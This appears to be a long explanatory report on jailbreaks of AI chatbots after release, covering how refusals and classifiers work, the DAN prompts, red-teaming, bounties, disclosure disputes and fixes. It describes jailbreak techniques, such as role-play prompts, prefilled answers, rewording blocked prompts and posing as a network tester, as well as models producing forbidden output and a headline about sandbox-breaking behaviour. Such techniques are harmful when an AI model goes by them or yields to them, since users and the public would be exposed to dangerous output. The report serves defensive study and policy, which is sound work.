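# Fixing jailbreaks after release: closed chatbots and open-weight models

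## Jailbreaks, hosted models and the meaning of a fix

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model to produce output that its safeguards should block. The word comes from phones and games consoles, whose owners "jailbroke" them to remove the manufacturer's restrictions. People began trading jailbreaks for chatbots soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and developers have been fixing their systems ever since. A company can change a model for every user at once if it keeps the model on its own computers, but it cannot change copies that people have downloaded.

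A chatbot is built around a large language model, a program that takes the text so far, computes how likely each possible next word is, picks one and repeats. The model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers learned in training. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, has 175 billion weights, which fill about 350 gigabytes. Anyone who has a model's weights can run it and alter it, for instance by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. GPT-3 was a closed model, meaning that OpenAI kept the weights and customers used the model over a network. In 2021 the research group EleutherAI released GPT-J, an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download.

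### The path of a request

Suppose a user asks a hosted chatbot to write ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The details vary by provider, but the largest companies in 2026 handle the request roughly as follows.

The application joins the user's message to instructions that the user did not write, then sends them to the model together. OpenAI (2024) set out one scheme for ranking instructions in the first version of its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. Every message carries a role, such as platform (OpenAI itself), developer, user or tool. The application assigns the role, so a user's message that claims to come from OpenAI still carries the user's label. When instructions conflict, the roles determine which ones the model should follow. In an example from OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, a developer has set the model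 up as a maths tutor for a ninth-grade pupil, and the developer's instructions outrank the pupil's. Neither of them can override the hard safety rules, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). This is how the ranking is intended to work, but the model has to learn it in training and can learn it imperfectly.

Next, a safety classifier checks the request. This is a separate automated detector that checks requests, answers or the model's internal activity and can block them. If it recognises the ransomware request at this point, the main model generates no text.

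If the request gets through, the model itself may decline, because refusal training has taught it to turn down harmful requests. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked six models 390 questions from categories that OpenAI's rules forbade, without using a jailbreak. Dolly, an open-weight model whose makers had not trained it on human feedback, answered about 86% of them. GPT-3.5, which had refusal training and was then the model behind ChatGPT, answered 41%, and it answered more often in less plainly harmful categories such as political lobbying and legal advice. The two models differ in other ways too, so refusal training may not explain the whole gap.

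Another check covers the answer. The system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) paired an input classifier with an output classifier that worked while the answer was still streaming to the user. This left a gap, because an answer that looks harmless alone can still be harmful as a reply to the request. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) closed part of the gap with an "exchange" classifier that reads the growing answer alongside the request. Their final version, built at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, begins with a detector that needs very little compute and draws on calculations the main model is already doing. The detector screens all traffic and passes only what it flags to a check that needs more compute. In a trial on live traffic, the whole system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, against 0.38% for the earlier design. False positives,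 the harmless requests that a safeguard blocks, therefore came to at most one exchange in two thousand.

The user gets an answer, a refusal or a fallback, in which the provider sends the blocked request to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes one such fallback. When the cybersecurity classifiers around Claude Fable 5, a June 2026 model, block a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Anthropic also sets those classifiers to block a band of probably harmless requests, called the safety margin, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary still finds nothing dangerous.

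Some safeguards work over a longer period than a single exchange. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), on the safeguards for its model GPT-6 Astra, lists offline abuse detection and a stricter refusal boundary for accounts the company assesses as higher risk.

The user controls only the words of the request on this path, along with any files or links that come with it. The provider controls the rest and can change it at any time without the user installing anything. Such changes can also loosen a safeguard. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* reports that the company moved a classifier's boundary after release so that it would block far fewer harmless biology questions. An open-weight download contains the model and its refusal training, but any classifiers around the model run only if the person running it chooses to use them.

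### Jailbreaks and their neighbours

A universal jailbreak is one technique that works across a wide range of forbidden requests, while a narrow jailbreak works for one or a few specific requests. Published definitions agree on this distinction but differ on how wide the range must be. In *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, a universal jailbreak can cross into unrelated subjects, from cyberattacks to prohibited sexual content. Cunningham and colleagues require it to work on a majority of the target questions within one domain, and their testers faced eight questions, all about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* refers to unblocking a wide range of cyber capabilities. A claim that nobody has found a universal jailbreak is hard to interpret without knowing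 the domain and how detailed an answer had to be to count.

People also disagree about which safeguard an attacker has to beat for the result to count as a jailbreak. After a researcher posted what looked like a jailbreak of Fable 5, an Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that it was not one. The company argued that the researcher had got the model past its own refusals, which leaves the separate classifiers running. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this narrower definition, but it is right that a prompt can defeat refusal training and still not produce anything the classifiers exist to stop.

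People often confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection, in which an attacker plants hostile text in material that the model will read. For example, a web page that an assistant is asked to summarise may contain orders addressed to the assistant. The user is typically the victim of prompt injection but is usually the attacker in a jailbreak. Simon Willison (2024), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", complained that people kept using it when they meant jailbreaking. *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reprints his definitions, under which prompt injection requires an application that joins untrusted text to a developer's trusted prompt, while jailbreaking targets the model's own safety filters. Developers treat the two as separate problems. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports Astra's resistance to each under its own heading, and *On OpenAI's Model Spec*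 quotes a Model Spec rule aimed at injection, which requires the model to treat instructions inside files and tool outputs as information and not as orders.

The two can overlap. In a survey of jailbreaks against AI agents (systems that use tools and carry out tasks in several steps), Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) separate how an attack enters from what it aims to achieve. In their scheme, planted text counts as a jailbreak if it makes an agent break a safety policy, but not if it only diverts the agent from its task.

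Ordinary security problems, such as a stolen customer password or a web server bug that shows one customer's chats to another, are not jailbreaks. Mia and colleagues mostly assume an attacker who can supply text but cannot modify the provider's trusted instructions, the model's weights or the servers. Someone jailbreaking a closed chatbot is in this position.

### "Do Anything Now"

The best-known early jailbreaks were the "Do Anything Now" (DAN) prompts, which circulated in ChatGPT's first year. The user asked the chatbot to play a character to whom the rules did not apply, and the prompt repeated this at length. CNAS gives DAN as its example of a universal jailbreak, since people could attach the same text to almost any forbidden question.

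Shen and colleagues tracked the spread of such prompts by collecting 15,140 prompts, dating from December 2022 to December 2023, from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets. They identified 1,405 of these as jailbreaks. The earliest copy of DAN in their collection appeared on Reddit on 8 January 2023. About a month later, variants were appearing in other forums, along with a more elaborate family of prompts that combined role-play with other kinds of deception and were on average more than twice as long. The researchers tested 55 jailbreaks from the eleven largest families on GPT-3.5, using the same 390 questions for each. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the forbidden output, averaged 69%, and the most effective prompt reached nearly 100%.

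Role-play was hard to block because so much role-play is innocent. Shen and colleagues mapped the prompts by meaning and found that most of the jailbreaks lay close to ordinary requests for games and stories, so the two would be hard to separate with a filter based on meaning.

The basic DAN family stopped spreading after October 2023. Shen and colleagues say continued patching by companies such as OpenAI is a possible reason. But people also stop sharing a prompt when a better one comes along, and the longer prompts were still circulating in November.

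### Why a model cannot take an ordinary patch

"Patching" is a software term, and it raises expectations that a language model does not meet. For example, a program might crash when someone types a name that is too long. An engineer reproduces the crash and traces it to a line that copies the name without checking its length. She adds the check, confirms that long names no longer crash the program, and runs the older tests to make sure nothing else has broken. The repair covers every overlong name that passes through that line, including names nobody has tried, because the fault was in a specific line of code that she could read.

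A model that answers a forbidden question has no single line of code to correct. The code that runs it is short and may be working perfectly. The behaviour comes from billions of weights acting together, and the model uses the same weights to write recipes and correct grammar. Developers can train the model on more examples, or put a detector in front of it that is also trained on examples. Either way, they are shaping a boundary between what the system answers and what it blocks. CNAS describes that boundary as an approximation from training data, which better data can sharpen but never make exact.

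OpenAI gives two reasons why training falls short of the intended behaviour, and both apply to jailbreaks. The first is that real use includes too many unusual situations for any training process to cover. The second is that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, and then behave differently in new situations. For example, a model might learn to refuse the DAN prompt because of its distinctive phrases, and never learn that a harmful answer is still harmful when a fictional character gives it. Its refusals would look the same either way until someone reworded the prompt.

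Software patches can be incomplete too, and parts of a hosted chatbot are ordinary software, so suspending an account or lowering a classifier's threshold only takes a change to a setting. Anthropic grants that no software is immune to vulnerabilities, but says they are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks. Its draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks allows for some that have no near-term mitigation because they exploit a fundamental capability of the model.

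### Four meanings of "fixed"

In the broadest sense, a fix is any change after release that stops a known jailbreak. A company that says it has fixed a jailbreak may mean any of four things, and its critics may have a different one of the four in mind.

At a minimum, a fix means that the reported prompt no longer works. Rerunning the prompt once proves little, because the model picks its words partly at random and may answer on the next attempt, so testers need to measure how often it refuses. After a jailbreak technique led to Fable 5's withdrawal, Anthropic introduced a new classifier that, by its own count, blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. A filter that matched only the exact wording of a reported prompt could do as well on a test of that prompt, but it would be nearly useless because it would miss reworded versions.

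A fix is worth more if it also stops variants of the jailbreak, such as the same idea in other words, in another language, or applied to another forbidden subject. Nobody can list all the variants, so a claim that a fix stops them is only as good as the set tested. A fix that looks solid can still fail on variants. After OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, most of the old jailbreak prompts rarely worked, but Shen and colleagues found that changing a small share of the words in the most effective ones made them work much more often.

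"Fixed" can also mean that a jailbreak technique still fails on later models. Fixing the current model does not guarantee this, because a new model has new weights and may lack its predecessor's resistance to the technique. Engineers call the return of a repaired weakness a regression, and they test for it by replaying old attacks. OpenAI says it did this for Astra with all the jailbreaks from its previous testing periods. On the company's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve, so other layers of protection had to stop those.

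Finally, "fixed" can mean that nobody can get the forbidden output from the system by any technique, known or unknown. A newspaper reader might reasonably understand the word this way, but developers do not claim it. Cunningham and colleagues write that no defence is perfectly robust, and Anthropic suspects that perfect resistance is not currently possible for any provider. Testing could not establish it either, because a failed search for jailbreaks shows only that those testers did not find one in the time they had. The provider of a closed model can be sure of it only by switching the model off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 for nearly three weeks in June 2026. The developer of an open-weight model cannot switch it off, because other people's copies keep running.

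## How jailbreaks are found and reported

A developer can fix only the jailbreaks it knows about. It learns of them from its own tests, from testers it invites, from strangers, and from noticing that a customer is already misusing the model. The people who find jailbreaks have very different levels of access to the system, and some have no obvious place to report them.

### Red teams on the staff and under contract

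Red-teaming means making authorised attempts to break a system's safeguards to find weaknesses. A developer's own staff can attack a model before anyone outside has it, and they know how the safeguards work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which covers a family of three models launched in July, reports that the company turned some of its red-teamers' harder attacks into a repeatable evaluation. In these attacks, the attacker probes the model over several turns of conversation, adapts to its answers and escalates.

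OpenAI also gave four private red-team organisations access to GPT-5.6 for more than a month, starting on 3 June 2026. Their special connection behaved like the finished product, except that it showed them how the classifiers labelled their messages. They could also read the written reasoning of the safety monitor, a model that decides whether to block flagged material. A real attacker gets none of this feedback and has to guess which safeguard blocked them.

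The testers' task was to find universal jailbreaks. A jailbreak provisionally counted as universal if it produced forbidden output on several test questions, and OpenAI then tried it on longer tasks. The company worries less about narrow jailbreaks in cybersecurity, because a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of turns, and needing a new jailbreak for each turn would make the work slow and expensive for a criminal. OpenAI reports that it mitigated everything the testers found before launch, but does not say how many jailbreaks they found.

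Many of the testers had worked on earlier OpenAI launches and built up their techniques over time. Their experience saves weeks of learning, but a team that returns for every launch may keep trying the kinds of attack it already knows.

### Government testers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body set up in 2023, tests leading companies' models by attacking them and reports the results to the companies. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on his team's work at the institute, Davies (2025) said the team had found attacks on ChatGPT Agent, GPT-5 and Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, reported them and worked with the developers on fixes. For GPT-5.6, AISI could see the classifier labels, the monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of the safety policies. The institute describes its collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. Anyone can attack a public chatbot,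 but this kind of access requires the developer's consent.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on research into more than 30 systems. The institute's testers found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards they tried to break. The answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

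Governments can also commission this work. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) mentions that FAR.AI, the non-profit Gleave runs, tests released models for governments and for the EU's AI Office.

### Automated search

Software can do much of the searching. OpenAI used over 700,000 A100e GPU hours to look for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. One A100e hour is the work done in an hour by an A100, an Nvidia processor from 2020, so the search would have taken a thousand A100s about 29 days. The methods included mathematical optimisation and reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error.

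OpenAI then ran the best universal jailbreak from the search on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, to test whether it worked across tasks and whether it made the model less capable, as elaborate prompts can. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the three models, succeeded on 83.0% of tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. With the safeguards on, the jailbreak succeeded on 10.0% of tasks during the first internal campaign. The rate for this jailbreak fell to 0% after OpenAI added mitigations.

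The 0% figure applies to only one jailbreak, which OpenAI had studied closely when it designed the mitigations. The 700,000 hours measure how much effort the company put into searching, and nobody knows what share of possible jailbreaks that search covered. AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 in every round of its own testing, often within hours.

Outsiders also automate the search for jailbreaks in closed models. In February 2026, AISI announced its own technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

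### Bounties and competitions

A bounty programme pays outsiders for the jailbreaks they find. Anthropic ran an early one with HackerOne, which manages such programmes, and offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak in a high-risk domain such as chemical or biological weapons. Participants attacked a safeguard system that Anthropic had not yet released, so the company could find weaknesses before customers depended on it.

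OpenAI's bounties reward jailbreaks that get answers to a set list of questions. In July 2025 OpenAI (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got answers to all ten of its biology and chemistry questions, starting from a clean chat. The first team to do it with several prompts would get $10,000. For the next round, in August, OpenAI (2025) also required that the prompt not trigger moderation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the top reward but cut the questions to five. By July 2026 OpenAI (2026) had raised the reward to $50,000 and was accepting applications on a rolling basis.

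Doubling the reward would make sense if the safeguards had become stronger, but it doesn't show that they have. The all-or-nothing test also leaves out information a developer would want. Someone who gets detailed answers to four of the five questions has found a serious weakness but doesn't qualify for the main prize, though OpenAI may choose to give a smaller award.

Participants in these bounties sign confidentiality agreements, so the public learns little about what they find. An open competition can publish more. AISI and the security company Gray Swan AI ran one in which members of the public attacked AI agents in a range of situations. Raconteur, apparently describing this competition, reports that 1.8 million attempts against 22 anonymised models produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, and that every model was vulnerable. That is roughly one success in 30 attempts, but the average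 mixes strong and weak models and skilled and unskilled attackers, so it does not predict how long any one person would need.

### Hobbyists and independent researchers

Anyone with an account can look for jailbreaks. The people who shared the DAN prompts in 2023 had no more access than other customers, and developers could read the prompts on Reddit. The Indian Express reports that some people keep new jailbreaks secret so they can use them before companies close the loopholes. Collections from public forums, like the one Shen and colleagues assembled, leave out these secret jailbreaks.

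Academic and commercial researchers often work with the same access as ordinary users. The Indian Express describes an Italian team that got past the safeguards of 31 AI systems by writing requests in verse. In 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania spent less than $50 attacking six models. Their misinformation prompts worked every time on chatbots from Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek, and more than 80% of their attacks on Google and OpenAI models succeeded. It is much easier to get an unsafe answer about misinformation than about biological weapons, so these rates don't show how often attacks succeed on the most heavily defended subjects.

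Public jailbreak claims can be hard to check, so when one is disputed, readers mostly have to decide whom to trust. In the dispute over the supposed jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, OffSeq's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* relays two further objections, apparently from Anthropic's side: the model had not produced some of the posted outputs, and the rest contained only general information that was already public. Software engineers have a standard place to record confirmed flaws, the numbered CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) list, but Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* points out that safeguard bypasses have no comparable process.

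### Signs of misuse in live traffic

A company that hosts its model can also look for the effects of jailbreaks in its customers' activity. When an account passes certain risk thresholds, OpenAI runs a deeper automated review, and in some cases a person also reviews the account. A single question about a software flaw may be innocent, but a review of the account can reveal repeated attempts to combine several flaws into an attack. Businesses that build products on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each end user, which lets OpenAI act against one person without cutting off the business's other customers.

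This kind of monitoring led Anthropic to one of the best-known cases of misuse. The Indian Express reports that the company found Chinese state-sponsored hackers using Claude to try to break into roughly 30 companies and government agencies. Invited testers could not have uncovered that campaign, because finding it required seeing who was using the model and for what.

The drawback is that the misuse has already begun by the time anyone notices it. The company also has to find it in a huge volume of traffic while trying not to block legitimate users whose work looks similar. Security professionals, for instance, attack their own employers' networks to test them.

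### What an hour of expert work measures

AISI often reports how long an expert takes to find a universal jailbreak. Its best-known comparison covers two leading systems released six months apart, between 2024 and 2025. For each, AISI timed how long an expert red-teamer took to find an attack that made the model comply with a large share of forbidden requests about biological misuse. Finding one took 10 minutes on the earlier system, because an already public attack still worked on it. On the later system it took more than seven hours, and the expert had to devise a new attack. The two attacks performed about equally well.

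The ratio is about 40 to 1, and the UK government spoke of "huge strides" when it announced the report. But the comparison covers only two systems and one subject, biological misuse, which AISI calls one of the most heavily defended domains. Davies's figures vary nearly as much within a single generation of models. One model took about five hours to jailbreak on biological misuse and about ten minutes on other harmful requests. Among the latest models from different providers, some took around 30 minutes and others around five hours. FAR.AI's results also differed between models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that combinations of simple public techniques produced tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models.

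According to The Decoder, AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the cyber safeguards of GPT-5.5, a 2026 model. This does not show a decline from the earlier seven hours, because that figure concerned biology and a different system. Measuring a trend would require repeated tests on the same kinds of request, with the testers' access and methods held steady or at least recorded.

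Davies calls time to jailbreak "a pretty rough metric". At best, it estimates how much skilled labour it takes to find the first jailbreak of a given kind. This matters because having to do more work will deter some attackers. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts did.

But the figure depends on what the experts already know. The ten-minute result mostly measured whether the developer had blocked a public attack. Blocking that attack could have raised the time sharply without making the system any better at resisting unfamiliar ones. Davies says his team develops more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders make progress, so a safeguard could get stronger while the hours stay the same. Experts who can watch the classifiers respond should also need less time than outsiders. And an hour of expert time may involve very little computing or a great deal.

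A jailbreak may take one person seven hours to find, but everyone who receives a copy can use it within seconds, as the spread of DAN showed. A long discovery time is therefore most reassuring when the finder keeps the jailbreak private or the developer fixes it before it spreads.

The time taken to find a jailbreak also doesn't show how much harm would follow. When AISI compared two systems, it checked whether the model complied. It warns that compliance may not indicate risk, because the information could be wrong or too hard for a novice to use.

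AISI found that models' capability only weakly predicted their resistance to jailbreaks. It compared their scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with their resistance to attacks from the public competition. The R² was 0.097, meaning that differences in capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in resistance. This suggests that models don't become robust simply by getting clever enough to understand that they should not help. Davies attributes the larger gains to deliberate investment, such as separate classifiers and additional training. That would also explain why one model can be hard to jailbreak on biology and easy on almost everything else.

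### The terms of a bounty report

As of August 2026, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with any concrete route for independent researchers to report a universal jailbreak that produces biological weapons information, and both used a bounty programme.

Researchers must first be admitted to a company's programme. OpenAI invites people from a vetted list and considers applications from others, and Anthropic also takes applications. Participants must accept a confidentiality agreement, which at OpenAI covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Anthropic's programme as barring participants from disclosing jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", outside the programme without express consent.

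The developer then grades the report. Anthropic pays on a sliding scale, using an internal rubric for how detailed and accurate the model's answers were, and has sole discretion over the decision. The programme covers only jailbreaks of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave object to this arrangement because the company that rates a jailbreak's severity also has a reputation to protect. Developers like to announce that their models withstood outside testing, and a confirmed universal jailbreak undermines that claim. Developers' rubrics also differ, so one may give its top severity rating to a finding that another considers minor. Gleave has unusually good contacts with developers because FAR.AI tests models for several of them before release. Even so, he and Barton-Cooper say that developers dispute severity, set their own timetables for updating safeguards and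 don't guarantee that they will act.

The confidentiality terms also cause a problem when one jailbreak works on several companies' models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think it is unclear whether someone who has reported the jailbreak to one developer may then tell the others. For ordinary technical flaws, by contrast, Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* asks anyone who finds a vulnerability affecting several AI services to report it separately to each organisation.

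A bounty's terms may deter some capable people from taking part. When OpenAI launched the GPT-5.5 bounty, commenters on the programmers' forum Hacker News complained that its confidentiality agreement silenced participants and that people whose submissions OpenAI rejected had no recourse. One wrote that the subject matched their interests but that a confidentiality agreement was a lot to ask. These few comments don't show how many researchers stayed away.

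### Reports from outside a programme

A researcher who is not accepted, or who will not sign, has fewer options. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 AI companies and found that 36% offered no channel for disclosing vulnerabilities and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI-related risks. Most of these companies are not frontier developers, but the large companies have gaps too. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from any vulnerability programmes they had. Those programmes accept reports of conventional security problems, such as a way into another user's account.

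Google, which argues that jailbreaks do not suit disclosure programmes, directs people to the feedback tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools and found that users can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but receive no acknowledgement and cannot track what happens next. Google also has a separate form for legal complaints, but warns that submitting it does not guarantee action. Neither tool has a place to describe the method that produced a bad answer, which an engineer would need to know.

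xAI's bounty terms sent reports about model behaviour to a safety email address. Barton-Cooper used it in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak, with screenshots that included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received an automated reply and nothing more. By his own account he had begun approaching the affected developers in September, through both official and informal channels. Some fixed the weakness, while others went on to release new models without addressing it. Later models from xAI resisted the jailbreak much better when he retested them. The company may have acted on his report without telling him, or it may have improved its safeguards for other reasons. A reporter who hears nothing cannot tell the difference, and does not know when publication would be safe.

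Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that jailbreak reports go unanswered partly because of legal liability, since a written record of a known danger could help someone sue the developer for negligence. They note that in April 2026 OpenAI testified in favour of SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm traceable to frontier AI, and later retreated from that position. This shows that liability matters to at least one company, but not that any developer ignored a jailbreak report because of it. Reports would also go unanswered if a safety team were overworked. Researchers have legal worries too, since probing a model for harmful output breaks developers' usage policies, and the usual protections for good-faith security research may not cover jailbreaks.

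Sometimes the behaviour continues after the developer receives the report. The security company LayerX found that Claude would attack a computer network if the user claimed to be testing its defences. LayerX told Anthropic, and The Indian Express reported that the loophole was still open weeks later. Closing it might stop criminals, but could also stop companies from testing their own networks. Anthropic may therefore have chosen to leave open what LayerX regards as a jailbreak, so that these companies can keep using Claude for testing.

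### The case for secrecy

Developers have good reason to keep a working jailbreak secret until it is fixed, because anyone who sees it before then can copy and use it without any skill. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this and agree that nobody should post a powerful jailbreak publicly before the developer has had time to respond.

There is a case for keeping a jailbreak secret even after it is fixed. Rewording can make a blocked prompt work again, so a "resolved" jailbreak may still give an attacker a head start. It may also work on another company's model. The forbidden answers are themselves dangerous, because updating a chatbot can't take back weapons instructions that people have already read. Testers with special access also learn how the safeguards work, which is reason enough for some kind of confidentiality agreement.

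These arguments are strongest for full prompts, harmful outputs and the inner details of safeguards, and much weaker for the fact that a jailbreak existed, how serious it was and how long the fix took. Barton-Cooper and Gleave make roughly the same distinction. They want researchers to be free to describe their work at a high level once the developer has fixed the problem or an agreed period has passed, and to inform governments and other affected developers at any time. Under the present terms, policymakers cannot see how often safeguards fail or how quickly companies repair them.

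Excessive secrecy can also cause leaks. Researchers who feel mistreated sometimes publish in anger or to force a quick fix, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite an independent researcher's recent release of six Microsoft vulnerabilities as a warning. They add that, as Anthropic has acknowledged, someone without a legitimate, well-paid way to report a jailbreak might sell it on the black market.

Both authors have a stake in the matter, since Barton-Cooper finds jailbreaks and FAR.AI tests safeguards. Their complaints about the confidentiality terms are still easy to confirm because the companies publish those terms, but their account of developers' motives is more speculative.

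### Open channels and a clearing house

In conventional software, coordinated disclosure is a compromise between silence and immediate publication. The finder reports a flaw privately and publishes it after an agreed time for repair. In September 2025, AISI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre considered how far this could work for AI safeguards. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that they saw the new OpenAI and Anthropic bounties as a potentially useful strategy. According to Professional Security, they also suggested good practice for schemes that pay for bypasses and for those that accept reports without paying.

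After the US government intervened over Fable 5, Anthropic invited security researchers to submit possible cyber jailbreaks of the model through an unpaid reporting channel on HackerOne. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone may submit without signing a confidentiality agreement and may publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. Researchers are also explicitly free to tell other affected companies.

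As of August 2026, Anthropic had no equivalent for biological or chemical weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains the difference more than the severity of the risk does, because the Fable 5 episode gave Anthropic a strong incentive to show that it handled cyber reports well. The timing supports their view, but publishing too soon could also do more harm with biological weapons, and a company might reasonably move more slowly there.

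Developers can also warn one another. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has brokered an information-sharing agreement among its members, who include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to share jailbreak data regularly under this agreement and to publish how much they use it. Until they do, outsiders cannot tell whether a member that learns of a jailbreak tells the others.

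In July 2026, a group from six US universities, including MIT, Stanford and Princeton, released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that outside researchers can use to report AI flaws. It sends reports through the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which has passed software vulnerabilities to the affected companies since 1988. CERT/CC arranges for findings to stay confidential while the companies work on repairs, then publishes an advisory, so no single vendor can suppress a finding indefinitely. FLARE-AI was still at an early stage in August, and it depends on AI developers choosing to engage with its reports.

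Barton-Cooper and Gleave go further and propose an independent clearing house for jailbreaks. It would accept reports all year from people whose identity it had checked, and outside specialists would help it grade the reports on a common scale. It would then notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After the confidential period, it would help the finder publish and would pay them a bounty from a fund supported by the developers. It would also release statistics on how many jailbreaks it had received, how severe they were and how long each model's developer took to fix them.

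A clearing house would solve several of the problems that Barton-Cooper met, most obviously the need to approach each company separately. It would also hold a store of working jailbreaks that criminals and foreign governments would want, so it would need strong security.

The process for reporting software vulnerabilities may not suit AI. *Mind the Gap* (2024), a position paper, argues that attempts to adapt existing reporting processes to AI security are "doomed to fail", partly because nobody has settled who owns a vulnerability or how to treat the intellectual property involved. Ownership is unclear, for example, when one company's model fails inside another company's product.

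It is also hard to decide when the confidential period should end. For ordinary software it can end when the vendors release a patch, but for a jailbreak the clearing house would have to decide how many reworded versions must fail before it calls the problem fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would allow publication after a reasonable time for repair, but a deadline is only fair if developers can usually meet it.

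## What a developer can change after release

When the company behind a hosted model learns of a jailbreak, it can change the instructions the model receives, the classifiers around it, who may use it, or the model itself. Depending on what it changes, the company can stop the reported prompt, its variants, the same technique on later models, or every technique.

The options below are ordered roughly from quickest to slowest, except that withdrawal comes last because of its drawbacks. Companies seldom publish how long a change took, so most of the speeds are estimates based on how each part of the system works.

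| What the developer changes | How fast it reaches users | What it can fix | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider instructions, the text that the provider adds to each conversation | Minutes to hours | The reported prompt and some variants | The model may not follow them, especially under attack |
| Features of the programming interface | Hours, or weeks if customers need notice | Every jailbreak that depends on the feature, on later models too | Attackers find another route, and honest customers' software may break |
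| Classifiers and their thresholds | Hours for a threshold, weeks for a retrained classifier | The reported prompt and many variants, sometimes on later models | They miss unfamiliar attacks and block harmless requests |
| Fallback to a weaker model | Hours to days | Nothing alone, but it limits the help a blocked user gets | It does nothing when the classifier misses a request |
| Account suspension | Minutes, once someone has noticed the misuse | None of the four: it stops a user, not a technique | The attacker opens or steals another account |
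| Identity-based access | Weeks, to set up checks and vet applicants | None of the four: it limits who can reach the riskiest capabilities | A verified user misuses the access or loses a password |
| Retraining the model | Weeks or longer | The reported prompt and variants, and later models if the training carries over | Other refusals may weaken, and older versions keep running |
| Withdrawal | Hours | Every technique, on that model | Every legitimate user loses the model too |

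### Instructions and interfaces

Provider instructions are easy to change because they are plain text. OpenAI uses them to set rules for when GPT-5.6 must ask for confirmation while operating a computer for its user, such as before a payment. OpenAI lists being able to update these rules "rapidly" as an advantage, but doesn't say how long an update takes. A new instruction is a weak fix on its own, however, because many jailbreaks are attempts to make the model ignore its instructions.

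Other companies' software uses the model through a programming interface, or API. Some APIs have let customers write the opening words of the model's answer, which makes a refusal less likely because the model tends to continue from the text it has. A provider can remove this option to stop the jailbreaks that rely on it, but doing so also breaks any legitimate software that used it.

Providers can also charge for failed attempts. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5 or Fable 5.1*, the company charges for some requests that its classifiers block before the model produces any output, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. An attacker whose software sends thousands of variations then pays for the failures too. The charge applies to blocks for biology, AI development and distillation, which means training another model on Claude's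 answers. Anthropic says these categories had the fewest false positives as of September 2026. Cybersecurity requests blocked at the same stage are free, so the many programmers whose harmless requests the classifiers block by mistake don't pay for them.

### Classifiers and the weaker model behind them

Retraining a classifier takes longer than moving its threshold. Anthropic announced its new classifier for Fable 5 on 30 June 2026, 18 days after the government order that led it to withdraw the model. The company conceded that the classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Later that summer, it spent several weeks making its biology classifier more precise and reported that this cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its own testing.

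The loosening continued in November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, with cybersecurity blocks down by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. The drop in blocks is consistent with that claim, but also with a more lenient classifier, and only testing attacks on both versions can show which explanation is right.

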